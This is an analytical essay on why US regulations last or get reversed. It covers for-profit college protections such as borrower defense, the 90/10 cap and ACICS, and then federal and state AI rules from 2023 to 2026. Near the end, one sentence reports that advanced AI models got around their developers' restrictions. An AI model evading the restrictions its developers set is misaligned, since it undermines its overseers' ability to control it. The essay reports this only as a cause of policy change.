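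### Borrower defense

Borrower defense lets students whose college deceived them ask the government to cancel their federal loans. In 1994 Congress told the education secretary to "specify in regulations" what kinds of misconduct count. The right is therefore in a statute, but its terms are in regulations, and each of the last three administrations to write those regulations replaced its predecessor's.

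The Obama administration published its version of the borrower defense rule in November 2016, to take effect in July 2017. Betsy DeVos's Department postponed it three times. Former students of a for-profit art school and a group of states sued, and in *Bauer v. DeVos* (2018) a federal judge ruled that the delays were unlawful. The rule took effect that October, more than fifteen months late. The students could show that the delay hurt them because the rule would have stopped colleges from forcing complaints like theirs into private arbitration. Nobody won a similar ruling against the gainful employment delays.

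DeVos's own rule, published in 2019, made loan cancellation harder to get and set a three-year time limit. In early 2020 both houses of Congress voted to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, with ten Republican senators joining the Democrats. Trump predictably vetoed the resolution, since few presidents will agree to cancel a rule their own administration has just written. The House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

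The Biden administration's 2022 rule let the Department decide claims before a borrower defaulted, and for whole groups of students at once. A trade group, Career Colleges & Schools of Texas, sued, and in April 2024 the Fifth Circuit blocked the challenged provisions nationwide. In January 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. Four days after Trump took office, his administration asked for a pause, but in May it told the Court that it wanted to go ahead and defend parts of the rule, Law360's *Department of Education v. Career Colleges and Schools of Texas* reported. As with gainful employment, the Department seems to have wanted to keep its power even where it disliked how Biden had used it.

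Congress ended the case before the justices decided it. The 2025 budget law suspended the 2022 provisions for loans made before July 1, 2035, and restored DeVos's rules, which were in effect on July 1, 2020. Sauer (2025), the solicitor general, told the Court that the government would therefore drop its appeal.

One sentence in a budget law may have made DeVos's 2019 rule much harder to remove. New York Legal Assistance Group had challenged the rule, and in 2021 a judge struck down its three-year limit. In May 2026 the Second Circuit held that the rule was now part of a statute, so courts could no longer review it as an agency decision. The three-year limit came back too. For-profit colleges are contesting this in Texas, according to a July 2026 litigation summary by the law firm Thompson Coburn. Career Colleges & Schools of Texas' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) challenges parts of the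 2019 rule as well as Biden's 2022 rule, which the industry had fought hardest.

A Biden-era settlement with borrowers has held up better than the regulation. Borrowers sued DeVos's Department in 2019 for leaving their claims undecided, and the Biden administration settled in June 2022. It agreed to cancel $6 billion in loans for students of 151 schools, and to decide later claims by January 28, 2026, or grant them in full. In November 2025 the Trump administration asked for another 18 months to handle about 250,000 of these later claims. The judge called that "totally unacceptable" and gave it until April for some of them and no extra time for the rest. The Ninth Circuit rejected the Department's appeal in July 2026. The settlement lasted because a judge supervised it and the borrowers could go back to court.

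### An accreditor and an owner's signature

Colleges need an accreditor's approval to receive Title IV aid, so the Department can put pressure on weak colleges by refusing to recognize a lax accreditor. The Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), which once accredited 245 institutions, had approved Corinthian and ITT campuses. The Obama administration withdrew its recognition in December 2016, and ACICS sued. In March 2018 a judge ordered the Department to reconsider because the education secretary had not considered all the evidence before withdrawing it. DeVos then restored the recognition. The Biden administration withdrew it again in August 2022, and ACICS closed in March 2024.

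The second withdrawal, in 2022, had little effect because ACICS had only 27 schools left, with about 5,000 students. Many of its colleges had found other accreditors while its status was in doubt, and others had closed. The colleges did not return after DeVos's decision, and ACICS ran a $2.1 million deficit in 2019.

The owner-signature rule did not last as long. When a college collapses, the government often can't recover what it is owed because the money has gone to the owners. The Biden administration therefore required the companies and other organizations that control private colleges to sign the colleges' agreements with the Department, which made them liable for the colleges' debts. The administration first issued the requirement as guidance, then made it a regulation in 2023, effective in July 2024.

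Hannibal-LaGrange University, a Baptist college in Missouri, sued over the rule, which required a convention of churches to co-sign because the convention chooses the college's board. According to the university's *HLGU Settlement Secures Right of Christians to Establish Schools*, the convention holds no assets, so its signature would not have protected taxpayers. The Department settled, and on January 16, 2026, it announced that it would stop enforcing the requirement, including against for-profit owners.

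Lawyers disagree about what the announcement covers. HMBR's *Department of Education Scales Back Enforcement of Program Participation Agreement* (2026) interprets it as covering only owners with few or no assets, while McGuireWoods' *Federal Student Aid Pauses Enforcement of Parent Liability Rule for Now* (2026) describes it as a general pause. The Department kept the right to require a signature case by case. Its under secretary, Nicholas Kent, said the law lets the Department make owners liable only when a college has financial problems.

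That may be correct, but the Department has not repealed the regulation. Dan Zibel of Student Defense said that dropping it without negotiated rulemaking was illegal. "Doing things by settlement is not how this is supposed to happen," he told Inside Higher Ed (*ED Scraps Biden-Era Regulation for Corporate College Owners*, 2026). The college that sued wanted the rule gone and the Department was willing to drop it, so neither side had a reason to defend it.

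| Protection | Instrument | Made | Undone | Means | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 cap | Statute | 1992, loosened 1998, tightened 2021 | Not undone | House repeal attempt failed in 2025 | In force, with looser guidance |
| 2016 borrower defense rule | Regulation | November 2016 | July 2020 | Unlawful delay, then a replacement rule | Still covers some older loans |
| 2019 borrower defense rule | Regulation, then statute | September 2019 | July 2023 | Replacement rule | Restored by Congress in July 2025 |
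| 2022 borrower defense rule | Regulation | November 2022 | April 2024 | Court injunction, then statute | Suspended for loans made before July 2035 |
| Withdrawal of ACICS's recognition | Decision on one accreditor | December 2016 | 2018 | Court order, then a new decision | Withdrawn again in 2022; ACICS has closed |
| Owner signature | Regulation | October 2023 | January 2026 | Settlement and announcement | Still on the books, mostly unenforced |

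### How far legal form explains the results

The 90/10 cap is the only protection in the table that nobody has undone, and the only one that Congress wrote from the start. That is some evidence that statutes last.

But the cap came from a 1992 law with several other protections, and most of the others did worse. Congress defunded the state review boards in 1995 and loosened the definition of default in 1998. It never repealed the ban on recruiter commissions, but the George W. Bush administration wrote twelve exceptions to it in October 2002, as The Century Foundation recounts. One let a college adjust recruiters' pay up to twice a year, as long as the adjustments were not based "solely" on enrollment.

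A memo the same month reduced the penalty for breaking the ban from returning all the aid involved to only paying a fine. The University of Phoenix settled for $9.8 million in 2004, when it might otherwise have owed more than $1.5 billion. The Obama administration removed the exceptions in 2010.

The 1992 law also denied aid to colleges that taught mostly at a distance. Congress lifted that limit for online courses in a 2005 budget bill, with support from both parties. In 2003, fewer than 50,000 students nationwide studied entirely online. By the fall of 2008, eleven for-profit companies alone had 435,000.

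Within about fourteen years, Congress or the Department had weakened all five of these protections, counting the cut from 15% to 10%. A new secretary can't simply repeal a protection set by statute, but budget cuts, generous definitions and small fines can still weaken it. Exact statutory wording helps protect a rule, but it also limits officials who want a stricter one. In 2025, the Department argued that Congress had written the formula for the 90/10 cap in such detail that the Biden administration had no power to exclude online programs from it.

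The Department stopped applying two of the regulations without a new rulemaking, which would have taken a long time. It postponed the 2016 borrower defense rule by notice until a court intervened, and it dropped the signature requirement in a settlement. The 2014 gainful employment rule also largely stopped operating when the earnings data lapsed.

### Veterans, and who else turned up

Congress probably tightened the cap in 2021 because the change had organized supporters. Neither party wants to offend veterans, and The American Legion's *Student veterans receive a huge victory* (2021) describes closing the loophole as something the organization had long sought. Students cheated by a college are harder to organize because they usually discover the problem after they leave, and few of them know each other.

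Bad publicity at the right moment, rather than veterans, seems to have kept the cap in place long enough to be tightened. In 2004 John Boehner, then chairman of the House education committee, introduced a bill to abolish it. Corinthian's chief executive supported him, and Bush promised in his campaign to relax the rule. Then the Department published a damning report on recruiting at Phoenix, and *60 Minutes* sent a producer with a hidden camera to schools owned by Career Education Corporation. She deliberately failed an admissions test, getting 43 of 50 questions wrong, failed a second one, and was still told she could enroll to become a medical assistant. Boehner's committee dropped the repeal in July 2005.

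Veterans' groups also backed the 2020 resolution against DeVos's borrower defense rule, and that was not enough to beat a veto.

In August 1994, the Clinton administration sent letters telling almost 2,000 colleges, many of them public or nonprofit, that they had triggered a review by state boards aimed at bad trade schools. It withdrew the letters a few days later because the data were wrong. The nonprofit colleges still turned against the boards, and the new Republican Congress defunded the boards in March 1995. The 2026 earnings test could create similar opposition once drama and teaching programs at public and nonprofit colleges start to fail it.

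### Whether colleges had too much invested to go back

The political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to big reforms after Congress passed them in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), and found that passing a law was not enough to make a reform last. Airline deregulation lasted because it abolished the agency that had controlled fares, and because airlines then built their businesses around setting their own. The 1986 tax reform closed many loopholes but did less to change who had power or what they wanted, and Congress went back to adding exceptions.

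Colleges mostly did not reorganize around the gainful employment rules or borrower defense. They spent money on compliance but were glad to stop. A college that had built a system for reporting graduates' debt gained nothing if its competitors had to build one too. The first withdrawal of recognition from the accreditor ACICS was an exception. It still had an effect after DeVos reversed it, because colleges that had gone through the trouble of finding a new accreditor had no reason to go back.

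In *Sticky Regulations* (2018), law professor Aaron Nielson argues that slow procedures, which critics usually say make it too hard for agencies to change their rules, have a benefit. He thinks companies are more willing to invest when they know a rule can't disappear overnight. Jason Altmire, the for-profit colleges' main lobbyist, made a similar point after the 2024 election. He told The Hechinger Report that simply withdrawing all the Biden rules would be "a bad outcome" because the next administration would bring in new ones, and he compared the back-and-forth to ping-pong.

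The industry values stability, but it and its investors seem to have cared more about what the rules required. Altmire's association complained that the signature requirement had made investors reluctant to put money into schools. It welcomed the end of the requirement, although the Department had ended it in the least predictable way available. In March 2026 the association joined the suit against both borrower defense rules.

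### Parties and timing

Every reversal in the table except the Fifth Circuit's injunction followed a change of party in the White House. The partisan divide over for-profit colleges that seems to explain this is fairly recent. The Century Foundation traces Republican efforts to control these colleges from Eisenhower to the first President Bush, who said the 1992 law would "crack down on sham schools". His education secretary, Lamar Alexander, had proposed the ban on paying recruiters by enrollment. A Democratic administration then enforced the law, so that change of party did not start a cycle of reversals.

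By 2001, the large chains had gone public and had money for lobbying. The second President Bush put Sally Stroup, a former University of Phoenix lobbyist, in charge of higher education policy, and for-profit colleges gave more than $228,000 to Boehner and his colleague Buck McKeon in the 2003–04 election cycle. Donations alone don't prove influence. Boehner's daughter had also done well at a for-profit college, and he talked about her at a hearing. But the switch came when the industry had the most money to offer, and Democrats had also been friendly to it.

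Since 2025, political party has been a less reliable predictor of how these protections fare. House Republicans voted for a bill that would have abolished the 90/10 cap, but the same bill led to the earnings test, and Trump's lawyers defended two Biden rules in court.

A rule's timing also affects whether it lasts. In *Regulation in Transition* (2019), Bethany Davis Noll and Richard Revesz describe how the first Trump administration attacked its predecessor's rules with methods that earlier presidents had used much less. It had Congress cancel recent rules, asked courts to pause lawsuits over others, and suspended rules that were already final. They expected later presidents to do the same, which would put at risk even rules made well before the end of a term. The 2016 borrower defense rule was a late one, published a week before the election. The 2022 rule came out two years before the 2024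 election but was still in court when the government changed hands.

An early start is not enough to make a rule last, however. An appeals court had already upheld the 2014 gainful employment rule when Trump took office, but the rule lasted no better.

### What the states did

State attorneys general can enforce their states' consumer protection laws without the Department's permission, and they were active even when the federal government was friendly to the industry. In 2005 a California agency sent an investigator posing as a student to the Brooks Institute of Photography, which Career Education Corporation owned. An admissions officer told her she could expect to earn $50,000 to $150,000 in her first year after graduating. None of the previous year's graduates had reached $50,000, and their average was $26,000. That year Charlie Crist, Florida's Republican attorney general, opened an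 investigation into a Corinthian campus.

The biggest result came in January 2019, while DeVos was dismantling the gainful employment rule. Career Education Corporation settled with 48 states and the District of Columbia and agreed to stop collecting about $494 million that former students owed it. No federal rule discussed here had by then cost a single company that much, and a new education secretary could not undo the settlement.

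State enforcement has limits. It usually comes after students have enrolled and borrowed. The $494 million was debt owed to the company, so students still had to repay their federal loans. Results also vary widely. The Illinois attorney general's case against Computer Learning Centers won $500,000 for 55 students. A state can refuse to authorize a college, but it can't make the Department enforce federal rules, as the states learned when they sued over the 2014 rule. The states are the best evidence that protection can survive a hostile administration in Washington, but they can't replace a rule about federal aid.

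### The case for letting elections change rules

Not everyone would agree that a short-lived rule is a problem. In 1983, when the Supreme Court stopped the Reagan administration from dropping a car safety rule without a good explanation, Justice William Rehnquist dissented in part, writing that a change of administration was "a perfectly reasonable basis" for an agency to reconsider the costs and benefits of its rules. People vote for presidents partly because of how they will regulate. If the Obama administration could publish a borrower defense rule a week before an election and make it permanent, the voters would have had no say over it.

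Rules that are hard to change can also be bad. The limit on distance teaching made sense for correspondence schools, but it would have blocked many good online degrees. The 2025 budget law, which made the earnings test hard to repeal, also protects DeVos's three-year limit. If the Second Circuit is right, presidents elected in 2028 and 2032 will not be able to remove that limit by regulation.

I think Rehnquist's argument is right about open reversals. DeVos's repeal of the gainful employment rule was a poor decision, but she proposed it, took comments and gave reasons that people could challenge. The argument doesn't cover the delays of 2017 or a signature rule that stays in effect while officials ignore it. Most voters had no way of knowing about either. It also isn't clear that the president always has the better claim to speak for voters. In 2020 majorities in both houses of Congress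 voted to overturn the 2019 borrower defense rule, and it survived because the president vetoed their resolution.

Frequent reversals also do more harm in student lending than in most areas, because a loan often lasts through several presidencies. The Department now decides borrower defense claims under its 1994, 2016 or 2019 rules, depending mainly on when the student borrowed. Two students deceived by the same college in the same way can get different decisions because one borrowed a year later.

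## Federal AI rules made in 2023 and 2024 and undone in 2025

When Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the presidency changed parties for the first time since the federal government had begun writing rules for modern AI. The Biden administration had made most of those rules in the previous fifteen months, largely through an executive order and guidance, which are the easiest forms to undo. The 2014 gainful employment rule was much better protected when Trump first took office because it was a full regulation.

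### The reporting duty for AI developers

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on October 30, 2023. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, such as writing guidelines and testing tools. Its main demand on AI companies was for reports, which Biden instructed the Commerce Department to require from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

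These companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected their model weights, the numbers that determine what a model produces. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days at full capacity to reach the 10²⁶ threshold, and longer in practice because real training runs fall well short of full capacity. Few companies could afford computing on this scale, so the duty fell almost entirely on frontier developers. They did not need the government's permission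 to train or release a model.

Biden based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense. Commerce first sent a mandatory survey to companies it thought were developing such models, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule requiring regular reports, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company planning a large enough training run in the next six months would have had to report every quarter, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

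The Biden administration left office without finishing this regulation or a January 2024 proposal that would have made cloud computing companies report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines. That proposal built on an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, the day before his first term ended.

### The institute, the memos and the chip rule

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and develop methods for judging their risks. The institute could not force companies to cooperate, but in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before release. According to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the institute did not depend on Biden's order because Commerce had created it under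 powers it already had. Members of both parties had sponsored bills to give the institute its own legal basis, but Congress had not passed one before Trump took office.

In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memo M-24-10 on the government's own use of AI. It required each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and publish a list of its AI uses. By December 1, 2024, agencies also had to stop using any AI that could affect people's rights or safety unless they tested it and kept monitoring it. A second memo that autumn, M-24-18, covered how agencies buy AI.

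On January 15, 2025, five days before the inauguration, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the last big rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It set up a worldwide, three-tier licensing system for exports of the most advanced AI chips, and controls on the weights of the most advanced models, unless their developers had released them publicly. The bureau said the controls were necessary for national security, and it added exceptions for buyers in countries that raised no such concerns. The rule took effect at once, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

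### Rules for companies that use AI

The White House focused less on deployers, the companies and institutions that use AI in a product, service or decision. Agencies mostly explained how existing laws applied to them.

In May 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces laws against job discrimination, published advice on software that screens job applicants. The EEOC said an employer could break the law if the software rejected a much larger share of one racial group than another without a good business reason, even if another company had designed the software. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on the reports and algorithmic scores that employers buy about their workers. The CFPB said the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to get the worker's permission before obtaining such a report, and to show the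 worker the report before using it to fire them.

The health department went further with a regulation published in January 2024. From January 1, 2025, companies that sell federally certified health record software had to give doctors and hospitals 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supplied with the software, including its purpose, its training data and how its developers had checked its accuracy and fairness. The regulation did not set a standard of accuracy. As with the disclosures that colleges had to make under the gainful employment rules, readers had to judge the information for themselves.

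### What the new administration did

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term, 448 days after Biden signed it. It was one of 78 executive actions that he canceled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A regulatory freeze that day also stopped the two unfinished Commerce proposals. Commerce had published the reporting proposal 131 days earlier and apparently never finalized or formally withdrew it.

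Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American "AI dominance". Where a change took time, they had to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime.

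The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* argued that revoking Biden's order had little direct effect because agencies had already done most of what it asked. That is true of one-off tasks such as agency reports, which stay published after the order is revoked. But companies were supposed to keep reporting to Commerce for as long as they trained large models, and without the order or a finished regulation, Commerce had no instruction to keep collecting their reports.

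Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memos, and it replaced both after 70, on April 3, 2025. The new versions kept much of the old ones, including chief AI officers, published lists of AI uses, testing before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. OMB dropped requirements to check specifically for discrimination and to let people opt out of AI decisions where practical. It also gave agencies another year to put the safeguards in place, although the original deadline had already passed. OMB probably kept so much partly because a 2020 law required it to issue guidance on agencies' AI use, so it could not withdraw the memos without replacing them.

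On June 3, 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted in January that the institute would at least get a new name emphasizing innovation. The center kept the job of making voluntary testing agreements with developers and evaluating risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its officials focused less on safety in general and more on national security and foreign competitors.

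The EEOC took its AI advice off its website by the end of January 2025. The CFPB withdrew its circular on May 12, along with 66 other guidance documents, saying it would issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. The laws behind both documents stayed the same. A worker can still sue over a biased hiring tool, but employers have less reason to expect federal officials to start a case. A 2023 CFPB circular also told lenders that they must give specific, accurate reasons for denying credit, even when an algorithm made the decision. That duty comes from a 1974 statute and its regulation, so withdrawing guidance cannot remove it.

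The health department could not drop its regulation as easily. In December 2025, eleven months after the inauguration, it proposed removing the requirement to provide information about predictive tools. The requirement stayed in force while the department took comments.

### The chip rule that stayed on the books

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The bureau promised to rescind the rule formally and write a replacement.

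The Commerce Department announced that it planned to repeal the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the announcement itself counted as a rule. Commerce answered that it was only a first step toward repeal. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) agreed that the planned repeal was not final, but found that the decision not to enforce the rule was. Commerce should therefore have sent that decision to Congress before it took effect. GAO also noted that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force.

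The law firm Pillsbury warned that the government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, so a company that had relied on the press release could in theory face penalties later. Commerce sent a draft repeal to the White House in February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to two posts on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) and *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the old rule on November 19, 2026, as part of a new chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau kept a few pieces of the old rule, including an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

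Commerce could probably have repealed the AI Diffusion Rule within weeks, whereas the Education Department has to convene negotiators and follow the master calendar. Commerce had issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments, and it repealed the rule the same way.

Because Commerce was not enforcing the rule, Chinese companies' operations outside China could buy advanced chips. Commerce closed this gap about a year later with guidance issued over a weekend. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips had been exported by then.

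### How long each rule took to undo

The table measures time from the inauguration because the rules were different ages when Trump took office. The last row gives the 2014 gainful employment rule for comparison, counting from his first inauguration in January 2017.

| Rule | Legal form | Published | What the new administration did | Time after inauguration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Executive order | October 2023 | Revoked it | Same day |
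| Reporting by AI developers | Proposed regulation | September 2024 | Froze it | Same day |
| EEOC advice on hiring software | Guidance | May 2023 | Took it off the website | Under 2 weeks |
| OMB memos | Guidance to agencies | March and autumn 2024 | Replaced them, keeping much | 73 days |
| CFPB circular on worker scores | Guidance | October 2024 | Withdrew it | 112 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within an agency | November 2023 | Renamed it and changed its priorities | 134 days |
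| Information on predictive health tools | Regulation | January 2024 | Proposed removing the requirement | 11 months |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Regulation | January 2025 | Stopped enforcement, then repealed most of it | 113 days, then 22 months |
| 2014 gainful employment rule | Regulation | October 2014 | Delayed parts of it, then repealed it | 45 days, then 29 months |

The 2014 rule was formally in force for five years, from July 2015 to July 2020, while Executive Order 14110 lasted less than fifteen months. Timing explains part of the difference, since the 2014 rule had more than two years under the president who wrote it. But legal form clearly mattered too, because the administration undid the order, the memos and the guidance in under four months, while both final regulations on AI were still on the books at the end of 2025.

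The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the chip rule eighteen months before its formal repeal, much as the Education Department had stopped scoring programs before it repealed the 2014 rule.

Trump took longer to revoke at least one Biden policy, a January 14, 2025, order on building AI data centers on federal land. It lasted until July 23, according to the revocation record in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The order suited the new administration's aims, and Trump revoked it only when he issued his own order on data centers.

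### Why the administration reversed the rules, and the replies

The order that revoked Executive Order 14110 justified its 78 cancellations with reasons about diversity programs, immigration and climate policy, not AI. Trump gave his reasons about AI three days later in Executive Order 14179, where he called the old policies barriers to innovation and said that AI should be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". In December, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's order as "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

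That is hard to reconcile with what happened while Biden's order was in force. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that US companies attracted about $100 billion in private AI investment in 2024. The order mainly required information from developers, and only from a few of them. The better argument is that companies had some reason to expect stricter rules, because Biden had also told officials to take steps toward making safety guidelines mandatory for power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure.

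Some Republicans in Congress fairly objected to the legal basis, since the Defense Production Act does not mention AI safety tests. Commerce presented its proposal as an extension of its surveys of the defense industry. That reading was at least plausible, but no court had to rule on it because the rule was never finished. Officials used the act, as they had used the words "gainful employment", to start work without asking Congress, and a future president who wants the reports back could still use it.

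The case against the chip rule was stronger. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* quotes the bureau calling it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions and trade risks, reported that Commerce also said the rule had damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as "second-tier". Nvidia, which sells most of the chips, had opposed the rule too, though it had an obvious interest in selling more. Jenner & Block replied that the worry behind the rule, that rivals would get the means to train advanced AI, was as serious as before. The year-long opening for Chinese companies supports that view, but it does not show that the AI Diffusion Rule was the right response, since Commerce could have enforced a narrower rule from the start.

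Critics mostly defended the AI Safety Institute by arguing that it served the administration's own goals. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that a stronger institute would help the United States lead in AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped organize more than 45 groups in support of the institute, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, warned that closing it would hurt industry as well as the public. Industry support may help explain why Commerce kept the institute under another name. No comparable group of companies asked for the reporting duty to continue.

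The administration's view of the risks also changed faster than its rules did. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change partly to models that got around their developers' restrictions and partly to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was very good at finding security flaws. By June 2026 Trump had signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release, less than seventeen months after revoking Biden's requirement that developers share their test results.

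## AI rules from 2025 to December 2026

Federal AI policy changed direction under a single president, whereas almost every reversal of the college rules followed a change of party in the White House. In 2025 the Trump administration removed most of the AI rules it had inherited and then tried to stop states from writing their own. In 2026 it began asking frontier developers to let the government examine their models, and in November it required new licenses for AI chips. By then, most of the binding duties on frontier developers came from state laws.

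### The attempt to block state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws as part of the bill that became the 2025 budget law. That law also created the earnings test for college degrees. Forty attorneys general opposed the moratorium, while Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a commentary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. On July 1 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, three days before Trump signed the law. Supporters tried to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again.

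Meanwhile, states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures that S&P Global took from a tracking firm.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against these laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has to come from the Constitution, a statute, or an agency acting under a statute. So the White House order mostly told officials to look for grounds they could use:

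- The Justice Department had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026.
- Commerce also had to withhold certain leftover broadband funds from the states on that list. JD Supra's *March 2026* (2026) put the money at stake at about $21 billion.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
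- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs".

The broadband threat was potentially the most powerful of these because states want the money, but the order applied it only as far as federal law allows. The Education Department could attach a condition to student aid because Congress had put the words "gainful employment" in the aid law, but the broadband law has no comparable words about AI. The administration freed up the broadband money through earlier changes to the program, and the legality of those changes is also disputed, according to Lawfare.

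The FTC published its statement as a proposal on July 1, 2026, almost four months late. The FTC argued that a state anti-discrimination law may push a developer to change accurate outputs without telling users, which would deceive them. That could happen in some cases, but many duties in state AI laws, such as telling people that software helped reject their application, don't require a developer to change any output. The statement is only guidance, so a later commission could withdraw it, and after *Loper Bright* judges don't have to defer to it.

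The order also told Trump's advisers to draft a law for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, most aspects of data centers, and the states' own use of AI. The administration published a National AI Legislative Framework in March 2026, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) describes as part of the same campaign. The framework is a recommendation that has no legal force unless Congress enacts it, and Congress had already refused to block state laws.

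### Colorado weakens its own law

Trump's order named only one state AI law, Colorado's. Passed in 2024, it was the first broad state law against "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Deployers of this software would have had to assess its risks in advance and adopt a written policy for managing them.

The law never took effect. Polis and the tech industry had called for changes from the moment he signed it. In August 2025 legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026). Polis then convened a group that included technology companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

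In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. They argued that Colorado was violating the First Amendment by imposing its views about diversity on developers. Joining the case was the administration's first court action against a state's power to regulate AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). On April 27 a magistrate judge paused enforcement for reasons unrelated to the First Amendment argument. Colorado's attorney general, the Democrat Phil Weiser, had agreed to the pause because legislators were expected to change the law.

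They did so within weeks, and Polis signed the replacement on May 14. Companies no longer have to assess the risks in advance or take steps to prevent discrimination, although the state's ordinary discrimination laws still apply. Companies must tell people when software has a material influence on an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days and offer a way to correct wrong data and request a human review. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) describes this as a change from comprehensive assessment to notice.

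The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. But the pause on enforcement covers it too, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI has 28 days after Colorado finishes its regulations to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general has agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request. Enforcement will probably start after January 1.

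Weiser's office has also promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that such a promise does not bind future decisions and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

Federal pressure probably sped up the rewrite, but it wasn't the main cause. The governor's opposition and the first delay both came before Trump's December order. The same governor signed the first version and its replacement, so undoing the first version didn't take an election.

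Other states also retreated. Utah narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025, and Virginia's governor vetoed an AI bill that he called "burdensome". Texas passed a law that is weaker than an earlier bill and requires proof that a company intended to discriminate. In 2026, however, Connecticut passed a law that stops employers from citing their use of software as a defense against discrimination claims.

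### What the courts have decided

xAI has sued over two other state laws, and judges refused to block either one. A federal court in California turned down its request for an injunction against a law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. xAI appealed, and the case was before the Ninth Circuit in April 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

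The other law is Minnesota's ban on AI tools that generate fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department backed xAI in the fight over this ban too (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This is a little odd, because Trump's order had told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws that protect children, and these tools can be used on pictures of children.

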